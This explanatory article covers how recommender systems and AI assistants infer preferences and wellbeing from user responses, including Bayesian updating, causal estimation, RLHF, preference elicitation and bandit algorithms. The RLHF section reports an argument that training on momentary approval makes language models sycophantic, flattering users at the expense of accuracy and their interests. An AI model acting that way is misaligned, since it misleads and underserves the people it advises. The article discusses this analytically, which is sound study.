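# Learning human preferences and wellbeing from users' responses to AI recommendations

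## What a response to a recommendation can reveal

A recommendation is anything a computer system suggests to the person using it: a film, a flight, a line of code, advice about a job offer. The person then responds. She may take the suggestion, rate it, ignore it, or come back a week later and report that it went badly. Engineers treat such responses as evidence about what people value, and they collect them on a very large scale. About 80% of viewing on the streaming service Netflix starts from a recommendation, and subscribers watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, all of them Netflix employees when they did the work. (The 80% rests partly on a publication from 2015.)

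These responses are harder to interpret because a play, a thumbs-up and a good night's sleep are different outcomes, and a system can increase one at the expense of another.

### Choice, stated preference, approval and wellbeing

A viewer tells her streaming service on Sunday that she wants fewer crime series and more documentaries. At 11.40 pm on Tuesday, the service suggests another episode of a crime series. She presses play, gives the episode a thumbs-up when it ends, sleeps for five hours, and on Wednesday wishes she had gone to bed earlier. Her request on Sunday was a stated preference, and pressing play was a choice. The thumbs-up was approval, a judgement she made right after watching. Her wellbeing is how well her life goes for her, and both the pleasure of the episode and the tiredness affect it. Her regret on Wednesday is some evidence about her wellbeing, though people also regret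 evenings that did them no harm.

Strictly, a preference is a ranking of options, so nothing the viewer did that week is itself a preference. Economists have often inferred preferences from choices, an approach they call revealed preference. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices a person would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may not answer honestly when asked directly, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. They add that people have preferences about their preferences (the viewer may wish she did not like crime series) and that behaviour can create a preference as well as express one. A viewer who accepts enough late-night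 suggestions may come to like late nights, so the system may change the preferences it is meant to learn.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an example to show why a person's choice can be an unreliable guide to what they want. A party guest has eaten nearly all of a bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

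One formal model splits a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part, and counts only the forward-looking part's preferences as the user's own. Each item on a platform has some probability, p, of catching the impulsive part, in which case the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise the forward-looking part decides whether to stay. If p is zero, longer sessions mean happier users, because people stay only while staying is worth more to them than leaving. As p rises, that link weakens, and a user can have long sessions and get very little out of them. The platform in this model aims only at the user's welfare, but it can still serve users badly because it treats time spent as benefit. The model is theoretical and gives no estimate of p for real people.

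Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that systems trained to predict behaviour are biased towards quick, emotional reactions, because these are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, and so easier to predict. Lerman presents no new data to support this argument. Responses also differ in how well they show what people value. People reply to a post because it angers them, or click on it to find out what it is, so Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat an explicit "like" as better evidence than a click that someone values an item.

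### Accounts of wellbeing and the questions surveys ask

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts their theories into three families:

- Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
- Desire theories hold that it consists in getting what one wants.
- Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a life better, and that their value does not reduce to pleasure or to satisfied desire.

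Hedonism, desire theories and list theories of wellbeing all face objections. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would supply a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real, and thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, which counts against hedonism. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with a free and endless supply. The addict satisfies one desire after another but seems no better off, which counts against desire theories. Critics call list theories elitist because these theories count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

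The desire account has had the most influence on how engineers and economists interpret behaviour. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices. On the simplest version of this view, the viewer who pressed play got what she wanted and was better off for it. Other versions give priority to a person's desires about her life as a whole, or to the desires she would have if fully informed. On these versions, the viewer's decision to press play at 11.40 pm is weak evidence that she was better off.

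Researchers mostly measure wellbeing by asking people about it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for official statistics, divides subjective wellbeing into three components in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of her life, affect is her feelings over some period, and eudaimonia is her sense that what she does is worthwhile and meaningful. The main question in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. Other questions cover how worthwhile people find the things they do, how much pain they have felt in the past week, and how happy, worried, calm or sad they were yesterday. Psychologists also use longer questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers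 positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

These questions match the philosophical theories only loosely. Questions about affect are closest to hedonism, and questions about life satisfaction are arguably close to a desire theory about one's life as a whole. If objective list theories are right, no self-report can settle whether a life is going well, and the OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing alongside income, health, safety and social connections. A question about "life as a whole these days" is also poorly suited to detecting the effect of one episode or one piece of advice, while yesterday's mood varies so much that the OECD advises against using its affect questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people.

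### Utility and noisy choice

To learn what a person values from her choices, a system needs a rule connecting the two. The usual starting point is utility, a number for how much she values an option, where a larger difference between two options indicates a stronger preference. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version in a flight-booking task with simulated users. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each user has a weight for every feature, from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values) in steps of 0.5. A flight's utility is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. A user with −1 on price and 0 on everything else wants the cheapest flight. Five possible weights on four features make 625 combinations,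 of which the study uses 624, presumably leaving out the user whose weights are all 0.

Those simulated users always pick the flight with the highest utility. Real people are less reliable, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for that. It gives the probability that someone chooses option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) and u(B) are the two utilities. If they are equal the probability is one half, and as A pulls ahead it climbs towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. With a utility difference of 1, the better option wins 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss whatever the utilities are. For more than two options the same idea goes by the name softmax, in which the ratio between the probabilities of any two options depends only on the difference in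 their utilities. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, use a softmax to describe how an assistant picks a flight to recommend, and they note a consequence that holds for people as well: mistakes should cluster where the best and second-best options are nearly equal.

Reversing the signs of β and every utility in the formula leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A viewer who hates crime series and reliably picks what she hates makes the same choices as a viewer who loves them and picks what she loves. Her utilities are therefore not identifiable from choices alone, which means that no amount of such data would determine them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in 2018. As Franklin and colleagues report it, an observer cannot learn both how rational people are and what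 they prefer from their behaviour without adding normative assumptions. In practice, analysts assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value, but the bowl of chips example calls this assumption into question.

### Updating a belief after one response

A system that does not know what a user values can assign a probability to each possibility and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every response. The rule multiplies each possibility's probability before the response (the prior) by the probability of that response if the possibility were true (the likelihood), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

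Suppose there are only two kinds of late-night viewer. For an owl, one more episode has a utility of 1 and stopping has a utility of 0. For a sleeper, the episode has a utility of −1 and stopping again has 0. The service starts out 30% confident that its viewer is an owl. It suggests an episode and she accepts. At β = 1, an owl accepts 73% of the time and a sleeper 27%. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.219 for the owl and 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.189 for the sleeper, and the owl's share of the total is 54%. How far the belief moves depends heavily on β:

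| β | An owl accepts | A sleeper accepts | Belief that she is an owl, after she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

A second acceptance at β = 1 would raise the 54% to 76%, and a refusal would bring it back to 30%. Some suggestions are more informative than others, and the value of information measures how much a response is likely to improve later recommendations.

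This calculation is accurate only if the likelihood is. Suppose recommending an episode makes people more likely to watch it, because it is already on the screen and searching for something else takes effort. Aridor and colleagues represent this effect as a bonus added to a recommended title's true utility when the viewer decides whether to watch. With a bonus of 1 and β = 1, owls accept the episode 88% of the time and sleepers 50%, so one acceptance raises the belief that the viewer is an owl from 30% to only 43%. A service that ignored the bonus would be too sure that the viewer was an owl.

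Language models do not necessarily do this calculation, even roughly. Qiu and colleagues compared several models from 2024 and 2025 with an assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly and initially treated all 624 users as equally likely. The exact assistant improved over five rounds of choices, whereas the language models often stopped improving after one. Training the models to imitate the exact assistant's guesses, including the wrong early ones, worked better than training them on the users' true choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined one of these models, a version of Google's Gemma 2. It agreed with the exact assistant on 84% of recommendations after training on the guesses, compared with 69% after training on the true choices. The researchers could also recover an approximate belief about the user from activity in the network's middle layers. This is a stronger result than good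 recommendations alone, because a system can make the right suggestion while holding the wrong belief.

### Why random variation matters

The size of the bonus is a causal question, which is hard to answer from a record of past behaviour. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) describes a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a hat recommended beside them. Simply counting clicks would attribute this one to the recommender, even though people who want gloves often want hats and the shopper might have searched for one anyway.

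The researchers could not switch off Amazon's recommendations, so they looked for chance events that would let them estimate the effect. Sometimes a product receives a sudden rush of visitors while direct traffic to the product recommended next to it stays flat. Demand for the recommended product has apparently not changed, so the extra clicks on the recommendation, divided by the extra visitors, give the rate at which it causes clicks. The researchers found more than 4,000 products with such rushes in nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people in 2013 and 2014, and concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. The data are old and cover one site, but any figure that counts where activity started, such as Netflix's 80%, may also include activity that would have happened without the recommendation.

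A randomised experiment can test whether a recommendation changes what people watch. If a coin flip decides which viewers see a crime series on their home page, the two groups will have, on average, the same tastes, bedtimes and plans for the evening, as well as the same unrecorded traits. If the group that saw the series then watches more of it, by a margin too large to be explained by chance, the recommendation caused the difference. In an ordinary log, the two groups may already differ in these traits, because the recommender showed the series to people it predicted would accept it.

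*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses Netflix data to estimate why a viewer to whom the service recommends a title is more likely to watch it than an average viewer to whom it does not. The researchers attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the targeted viewer was already more inclined to watch. Another 41.9% is targeting, meaning that a recommendation has a larger effect on the people the service picks than on others. The remaining 6.8% is the effect of showing the title to just anyone. They also estimate that replacing the system with random recommendations would cut viewing by 16%, though this does not measure the effect of removing recommendations altogether. These estimates come from a statistical model which assumes that variation in what the service showed was effectively random after accounting for what the service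 knew about each viewer. When the researchers tested the model against a randomised experiment, its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results.

### Reward signals and RLHF

Responses can also train a system directly by supplying a reward signal, a number that training tries to increase. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward for each, and adjusts so that well-rewarded actions become more common. A rule for the reward is easy to write for chess but very hard to write for "a helpful answer". Manning's textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) emerged for cases where the rule is hard to write. People compare answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers fit a second model to these comparisons, commonly with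 the Bradley–Terry formula, to give each answer A a score u(A). They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because a single score is fitted to many people's comparisons, it combines the preferences of raters who may disagree.

Such a score rewards approval at the moment of reading. In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept this for summaries and code, where people can judge success on the spot, but object to it for advice about relationships or hard decisions. They argue that it encourages sycophancy in those cases, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Later regret, or progress towards a goal, would be a better target, but those outcomes arrive late, few people report them, and they are hard to trace to a particular answer. A streaming service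 faces the same decision with its late-night viewer. Rewarding the play, the thumbs-up or the absence of regret on Wednesday will each produce a different recommender.

### Three questions for each case

When reading a study of responses to recommendations, it helps to ask what the researchers varied, what response they recorded, and what they inferred from it. Aridor and colleagues analysed an experiment in which Netflix varied its recommendation algorithm. For 60 days in early 2025, some of the 8.6 million participating subscribers kept a frozen version while the rest received every improvement. Netflix recorded what people played, and the researchers inferred that better recommendations increase total viewing and shift it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Plays alone cannot show whether the subscribers were better off. Zielnicki and colleagues, who also used Netflix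 data, expressly decline to make precise claims about what recommendations are worth to the people who receive them.

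## Recommendations chosen to double as questions

If a streaming service recommends an episode that owls and sleepers would both accept, the viewer's response will not show which she is. Bayesian preference elicitation is the study of which question to ask a person, given a probability distribution over what she might value and a model of how she answers. It began with interviews, in which asking and recommending were separate steps. One surprising result is that, under certain assumptions, when a system shows several items at once, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask.

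### Which questions are worth asking

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies a pregnant woman's choice between two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, such as Down's syndrome, and no test. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more than amniocentesis, but it is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier. After the result, she may have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. The model has more than 70 possible outcomes, and the best choice depends heavily on how she feels about some of them, particularly a miscarriage or having a child with Down's syndrome.

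Decision analysts traditionally measure such feelings with a standard gamble. The patient chooses between some outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The analyst varies p until the patient is indifferent, and that value of p is her utility for the outcome. Repeating this for 70 outcomes could take hours, and people tire and contradict themselves. Clinicians often instead used a single utility function for every patient, which led to the recommendation that all women over 35 have prenatal testing.

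Chajewska and colleagues proposed starting from a probability distribution over utility functions, which a hospital could estimate from earlier patients. The system finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under this distribution, asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a threshold. Consecutive questions often concern different outcomes, because the system does not need to determine any single utility exactly.

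The calculation is easier to follow with three items and two types of user, each equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the first type | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Utility to the second type | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Expected utility | 5 | 5 | 7 |

An item's expected utility is its average utility across the preferences the user might have, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each. EU\* is the highest expected utility of any single item. Here item C has the highest expected utility, so EU\* is 7.

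Now suppose the system can ask the user to choose between A and B before it recommends anything. The posterior expected utility (PEU) of a question is what the system can expect to achieve after hearing the answer. For a set of items S from which the user picks one,

PEU(S) = Σ P(she picks x) × EU\*(after she picks x)

where the sum runs over the items x in S. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over recommending straight away:

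EVOI(S) = PEU(S) − EU\*

If users never make mistakes, the system can tell which type a user is from whether they pick A or B. It can then recommend an item worth 10 to that user. PEU is 10 and EVOI is 3, so the question is worth asking if the user values the time and patience it takes at less than 3.

Under EVOI, an answer that cannot change the recommendation has no value, however uncertain the system was about it. EVOI therefore differs from a measure of how much the system learns, and the difference showed up in an early test on film ratings. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012; first published in 2003) used the EachMovie dataset, cut down to 1,003 films and 5,831 people who had rated at least 75 of them. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. The researchers gave their system a few of a person's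 ratings, let it ask for one more, and had it recommend the film with the highest predicted rating. They then compared the person's actual rating of that film with her rating of her favourite among the films they had held back.

Choosing the extra film by EVOI narrowed this gap significantly more than choosing it at random, especially when the system started with few ratings. Asking about the films with the most unpredictable ratings did hardly any better than random choice, probably because many of those films would never have been the top recommendation. The answers in this test came from real people, though the system could ask only about films they had already rated.

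### Why the best set is also the best question

On a shopping page, the same few items can serve as both the question and the recommendation. They should be items the user will probably like, given what the system already believes, and the user's choice among them should separate possibilities the system cannot yet tell apart. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that these two goals need not conflict for a set of items. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the fullest account of the result.

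They measure the quality of a set as a recommendation by its expected utility of selection (EUS), which is the expected utility of whichever item the user picks:

EUS(S) = Σ P(she picks x) × EU(x, after she picks x)

EUS measures the expected utility of the item the user picks, while PEU measures the expected utility of the best item in the whole catalogue once the system knows that pick. PEU can never be lower than EUS, because the system can always recommend the item the user just picked.

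EUS and PEU are both 10 for the set {A, B}. For {A, C}, the first type picks A and gets 10, and the second picks C and gets 7, so EUS is 8.5. But picking C reveals that the user is the second type, and the system could then recommend B, so PEU is still 10. {A, C} is therefore as good a question as {A, B}, although it is a worse recommendation.

The best pair doesn't include C, even though C is the best single item. Systems that show the items with the highest individual scores will miss such pairs. Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with four laptops and two equally likely buyers, one who cares only about processor speed and one who cares only about battery life. The two balanced laptops have the highest expected utility, at 0.55 each, but their EUS as a pair is only 0.6. The two extreme laptops score 0.525 each, but their EUS as a pair is 1.0 because each buyer finds exactly what she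 wants.

The proof that the best set to recommend is also a best question uses an operation, T, that turns any question S, a set of items to choose from, into a set of recommendations. T(S) contains what the system would recommend next after each item the user might pick from S. For example, when S is {A, C}, the system would recommend A if the user picked A and B if the user picked C, so T(S) is {A, B}.

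When the system uses S as a question, each user ends up with the item in T(S) that matches her answer. If the system showed her all of T(S) instead, she could take that item or one she liked better. Provided she chooses without mistakes, she cannot do worse, so EUS(T(S)) ≥ PEU(S).

Now let S\* be the best set to recommend, and suppose some other set of the same size, Q, were a better question. Then

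EUS(T(Q)) ≥ PEU(Q) > PEU(S\*) ≥ EUS(S\*)

which would make T(Q) a better recommendation than S\*. That contradicts the choice of S\*, so no such Q exists. It also follows that EUS and PEU are equal for S\*. Once the user has picked from the best set, nothing else in the catalogue is a better recommendation than the item in her hand. The system never needs to ask about imaginary products either, which matters because behavioural researchers often criticise questions about hypothetical items.

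A short version of the work, Viappiani and Boutilier's *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, has the subtitle "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" This is true when the system recommends a set and the user wants one item and picks one. When the system can recommend only a single item, the trade-off returns. Both types of user would accept C, so recommending it is worth 7 but reveals nothing. Recommending A is worth only 5 on average, but the user's response would reveal their type. Services that learn from live traffic often can recommend only one item at a time and so face this trade-off. The theorem also does not cover cases where the items in a set affect each other's value, as the courses of a meal do.

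Viappiani and Boutilier prove a parallel theorem for systems that have a set of possible utility functions but no probabilities, and that aim to limit worst-case regret. Regret is the gap in utility between the best item for the user and the one she gets. In the example, the maximum regret is 3 for C, 10 for A or B, and 0 for the set {A, B}. In simulations with 187 student rentals, this approach needed about 35 questions on average to guarantee the best flat when it showed three at a time, and about 20 when it showed five. It had usually found the best flat well before it could prove that it was the best. Its main weakness is that it cannot deal naturally with mistaken answers.

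### What happens when people pick wrongly

Suppose users choosing between A and B pick the wrong one 20% of the time. After a user picks A, the system assigns 80% probability to the user being the first type, so A has an expected utility of 8. That is still better than C, but PEU drops from 10 to 8 and EVOI from 3 to 1. If users are wrong 30% of the time, A's expected utility after a pick of A is 7, the same as C's, and EVOI is 0. At higher error rates, the system should ignore the answer and recommend C.

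This is the constant-noise model, in which the chance of a mistake does not depend on how much worse the wrong item is. The theorem still holds under this model with a small change: the best recommendation set of *at most* k items is also the best question of at most k items. "At most" is needed because an extra item gives the user another chance to choose wrongly. At a 40% error rate, showing A and B has an EUS of 6, and showing C alone is better.

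Under the Bradley–Terry and softmax models, in which mistakes are likeliest between close options, the theorem no longer holds exactly, because the best set to recommend and the best question can now be different sets. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the EUS of the best recommendation set falls short of the PEU of the best question by at most

(1/β) × L((k − 1)/e)

where β measures how closely choices follow utility, k is the number of items and L is the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·exp(x). For a pair this comes to about 0.28/β. The loss is limited because costly mistakes are rare and common mistakes are cheap. A gap in utility as small as this bound would be so hard to notice that a user comparing two items that far apart would choose the worse one 43% of the time.

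That guarantee is reassuring only if the bound is small compared with what a question can gain. If users confuse A and B 20% of the time, β is about 0.14 and the bound is about 2. The EVOI of asking about A and B is only 1, so the guarantee does not show that the best set to recommend is a useful question at all. Questions that looked equally good before can also differ in value under this kind of noise. The first type of user values A at 10 and C at 7, so at the same β she picks A over C only 60% of the time. The second type picks C over A 73% of the time. Neither answer is then strong enough evidence for the system to stop recommending C, so the EVOI of {A, C} falls to 0, while that of {A, B} is still 1.

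In a five-item example from Viappiani and Boutilier, heavy noise in the user's answers makes the best pair to recommend different from the best pair to ask about. The pair with the highest EUS has an EVOI of 0.005, against 0.020 for the best question. Both values are tiny because answers that unreliable are worth little whatever the system asks. With milder noise, the same pair is best for both purposes.

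### Finding a good set in a large catalogue

The equivalence saves a lot of computation because a system can score a set by EUS using only the items in it. Scoring the set directly as a question would require searching the whole catalogue for the best recommendation after every possible answer. Even with EUS, checking every set soon becomes impractical. In the simulations with 187 rentals, finding the best set of three took 98 seconds.

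A greedy method, which starts with the best single item and keeps adding whichever item raises EUS the most, took 0.07 seconds. It works reasonably well because EUS is submodular when users make no mistakes, meaning that an item adds less to a large set than to a smaller set within it. A classic theorem then guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the highest possible EUS, and the same share of the highest PEU. That share is 75% for pairs and 70% for trios, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as sets grow. In the example, greedy search picks C and then A or B, for an EUS of 8.5 out of 10.

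The guarantee is about total utility, though, and implies much less about EVOI. Three quarters of 10 is 7.5, which is only 0.5 more than the system would get by recommending C without asking anything. Under constant noise, a randomised version of the greedy method guarantees only 1/e, about 37%, on average.

Another method, query iteration, applies the operation T repeatedly until the set stops improving. It turns the greedy set {A, C} into {A, B} in one step. It has no comparable guarantee and can get stuck, for example if it starts from C alone, but it was the fastest method in the simulations. When simulated users answered without mistakes, greedy search did almost as well as checking every pair of rentals and found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. With noisy answers and a different dataset of 506 Boston housing records, greedy search settled on an inferior item in a small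 number of runs, while query iteration performed well. All the users were simulated, and the system knew the distribution from which their tastes came. The results therefore support the search methods but do not show that people answer as the models assume.

A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) avoids searching through them one by one. It lets the attributes of the items in a question vary continuously, as if any combination could exist, and writes EVOI as a function of those attributes. Standard machine-learning software can then adjust the attributes step by step to raise EVOI. The method then replaces each imaginary item with the nearest real one. Vendrov and colleagues report that this matches the best existing methods and handles much larger catalogues. They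 also use it to build questions that mention only a few attributes of each item, which would suit a voice assistant, since few people want to hear two full product descriptions.

Advice can work the same way as products. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) consider people who want to overturn an automated decision, such as a refused loan. A standard system might tell an applicant to cut her monthly spending without knowing that she has large medical bills from a recent illness. Their system shows her a few alternative plans, chosen by EUS, and uses her pick to revise its estimate of how hard each change would be for her, which her past purchases might never show. After a handful of such questions, it found plans that took users up to 50% less effort than plans from methods that ignore individual differences.

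### Looking only one question ahead

The EVOI used so far is myopic: it assumes that the system will ask one question and then make its final recommendation. This can make a useful series of questions look worthless. Suppose the system can ask the user to choose between A and B more than once, and that each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong. The total value of the answers is then as follows:

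| Chance that an answer is wrong | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

At 30%, one answer cannot justify moving away from C, but two matching answers can. They make the system 84% sure of the user's type, and the matching item is then worth 8.4. A system that looks only one question ahead calculates that asking is worth 0, so it recommends C without asking anything, even if questions take almost no effort to answer. Boutilier and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen with film ratings, when two ratings together would greatly change the system's predictions but neither would change them alone.

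Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole conversation as one decision problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model for making a series of decisions when the true state of affairs is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function.) At each point the system can recommend something and finish, or pay the cost of another question. Leaving out any discount for delay, the value V of holding a given belief is

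V(belief) = max{ EU\*, max over q [ −cost(q) + Σ P(answer) × V(belief after answer) ] }

where q ranges over the possible questions. The myopic method puts EU\* in place of the V on the right-hand side, and so ignores everything the system might ask later. The full equation is very hard to solve, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier's approach is to compute an approximate solution in advance, so that the system can respond quickly once the conversation starts.

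*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) offers a fix that needs less computation. Tolpin and Shimony noticed the problem while tuning industrial imaging machines. Their system chooses between items after taking noisy measurements that use up resources. In their main example, one item has a known utility of 0.5, and the other is worth either 1 or 0. A single measurement of the uncertain item isn't worth the resources it uses, but several in a row are, and the benefit of each extra measurement grows until the third. Their "blinkered" method estimates the value of taking any number of measurements of the *same* item, measures the most promising item once, and then recalculates.

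In simulations with two items and at most five measurements, this improved the average result by up to 0.30, out of a possible 0.5. With four items it usually helped more, though in two of the 16 settings it did very slightly worse than the myopic method. The blinkered method would solve the repeated A-or-B problem but would miss two different questions that are useful only together.

Repeated questions help only if the mistakes are independent. The viewer who accepts crime series late at night may be making the same mistake each time, if it is a mistake, and a fifth acceptance would then only make the service more confident in the wrong conclusion. Asking on Sunday afternoon might be more informative than asking again on Tuesday night. Calculating EVOI would not reveal this, because the calculation assumes that the response model is correct and measures value in the utilities inferred with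 that model. Viappiani and Boutilier call the assumption of an underlying utility function a methodological convenience, and acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while making a decision. If the late-night choices are a poor guide to the viewer's wellbeing, a question with a high EVOI may mainly help the service predict what she will choose late at night.

### Questions written by language models

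All the systems described so far choose their questions from a fixed menu of pairs of items, films to rate, or gambles over known outcomes. A language model can ask anything, including whether tonight's film is for the viewer alone or for her children too. A choice between two films would reveal this less directly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They prompted a language model to interview people using open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions or borderline examples, and then to predict their decisions in new cases. The decisions concerned which articles to recommend, a moral question, and which email addresses a website should accept.

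The answers were often more useful for prediction than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled, and participants said the interviews took less effort than either. The interviews also raised considerations that people had not thought of. That is an advantage over a fixed menu, but it complicates measurement, because a question that makes someone think of something new may change her preferences as well as reveal them.

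GATE's interviewer wrote whatever question seemed informative, without calculating EVOI, and the researchers judged the results by how well the model predicted people's decisions. The EachMovie experiment suggests caution, because questions that reduce uncertainty may do little to improve the final recommendation. To calculate EVOI, a model would have to estimate how likely each answer is, how its belief would change after each one, and what it would then recommend. The untrained models in the flight-booking study by Qiu and colleagues were weak at the second step, and a model that makes poor use of answers is unlikely to estimate their value well in advance. The training that improved recommendations in that study might also improve a model's choice of questions, but better recommendations alone do not show that it would.

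## Testing recommendations on live users

In the earlier example with two types of user, a service that can show only one item does best on a single visit by recommending C, which suits both types fairly well. If the user comes back once, showing A first to learn her type is worth 15 in total (5, then 10), while showing C twice is worth 14. The advantage of showing A first grows with every further visit. This calculation assumes that her tastes stay the same between visits and that seeing A does not change them.

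### The bandit problem

Recommending an item partly to see how the user responds is called exploration, and recommending whatever looks best so far is called exploitation. Statisticians study the trade-off between them as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Each pull gives a payout and information about that machine only. On a news site, each article is an arm, each visit is a pull, and the payoff is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The site tries to keep its regret low, here the number of clicks it loses by not always showing the best article.

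A simple method, ε-greedy, shows the article with the highest click rate so far on most visits and a random article on a small fraction, ε, of them. It wastes some of those random visits on articles that earlier visits have already shown to be unpopular. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods avoid this by adding a bonus to each article's estimated click rate and showing the article with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as data about the article accumulates. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each article from a probability distribution based on the data so far, then shows the article with the highest draw. An article with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

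### LinUCB on Yahoo's front page

Editors at Yahoo kept a pool of about 20 articles for the most prominent panel on the company's front page and refreshed it every hour. Past clicks were of limited use for choosing among the articles, because they kept changing and many visitors were new. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu et al., 2010) presented LinUCB, an algorithm designed for this situation that uses information about the visitor as well as each article's past clicks.

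LinUCB describes each visitor by a list of numbers, x. At Yahoo there were six: five for how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and a constant. The algorithm assumes that the chance of a click is a weighted sum of these numbers, with a separate set of weights, θ, for every article. For each article it keeps a matrix A, which records what kinds of visitor have seen the article, and a vector b, which records what kinds have clicked on it. A starts as the identity matrix and b as zeros. On each visit, LinUCB does the following:

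1. It estimates each article's weights as θ = A⁻¹b.
2. It gives each article the score x·θ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).
3. It shows the article with the highest score and records r = 1 for a click or r = 0 for none.
4. For that article only, it adds xxᵀ to A and r·x to b.

In the score, x·θ is the estimated chance of a click. The square root measures how uncertain that estimate is for this kind of visitor, and α sets how much the uncertainty counts.

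If the site has no information about its visitors, x is just 1, A is one more than the number of times the article has appeared, and b is its number of clicks. With α = 0.5, an article with 10 clicks from 99 showings has an estimate of 10/100 = 0.10 and a bonus of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, for a score of 0.15. A new article has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 0.5, so LinUCB shows the new one until 11 visitors in a row have ignored it, when its score drops to 0.14. Now suppose LinUCB has data on visitors' interests, and all 11 were sports fans. For a finance reader who has nothing in common with them, the new article's bonus would still be 0.5, so LinUCB would try it on finance readers too.

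Li and colleagues compared LinUCB with simpler methods. Each algorithm learned from one stream of visits, and a second stream simply received the article that the algorithm currently rated best. A click rate of 1 is what random choice achieves:

| Algorithm | Uses visitor information? | Click rate while learning | Click rate when applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| UCB | No | 1.57 | 1.59 |
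| ε-greedy | Yes | 1.31 | 1.77 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.65 | 1.80 |

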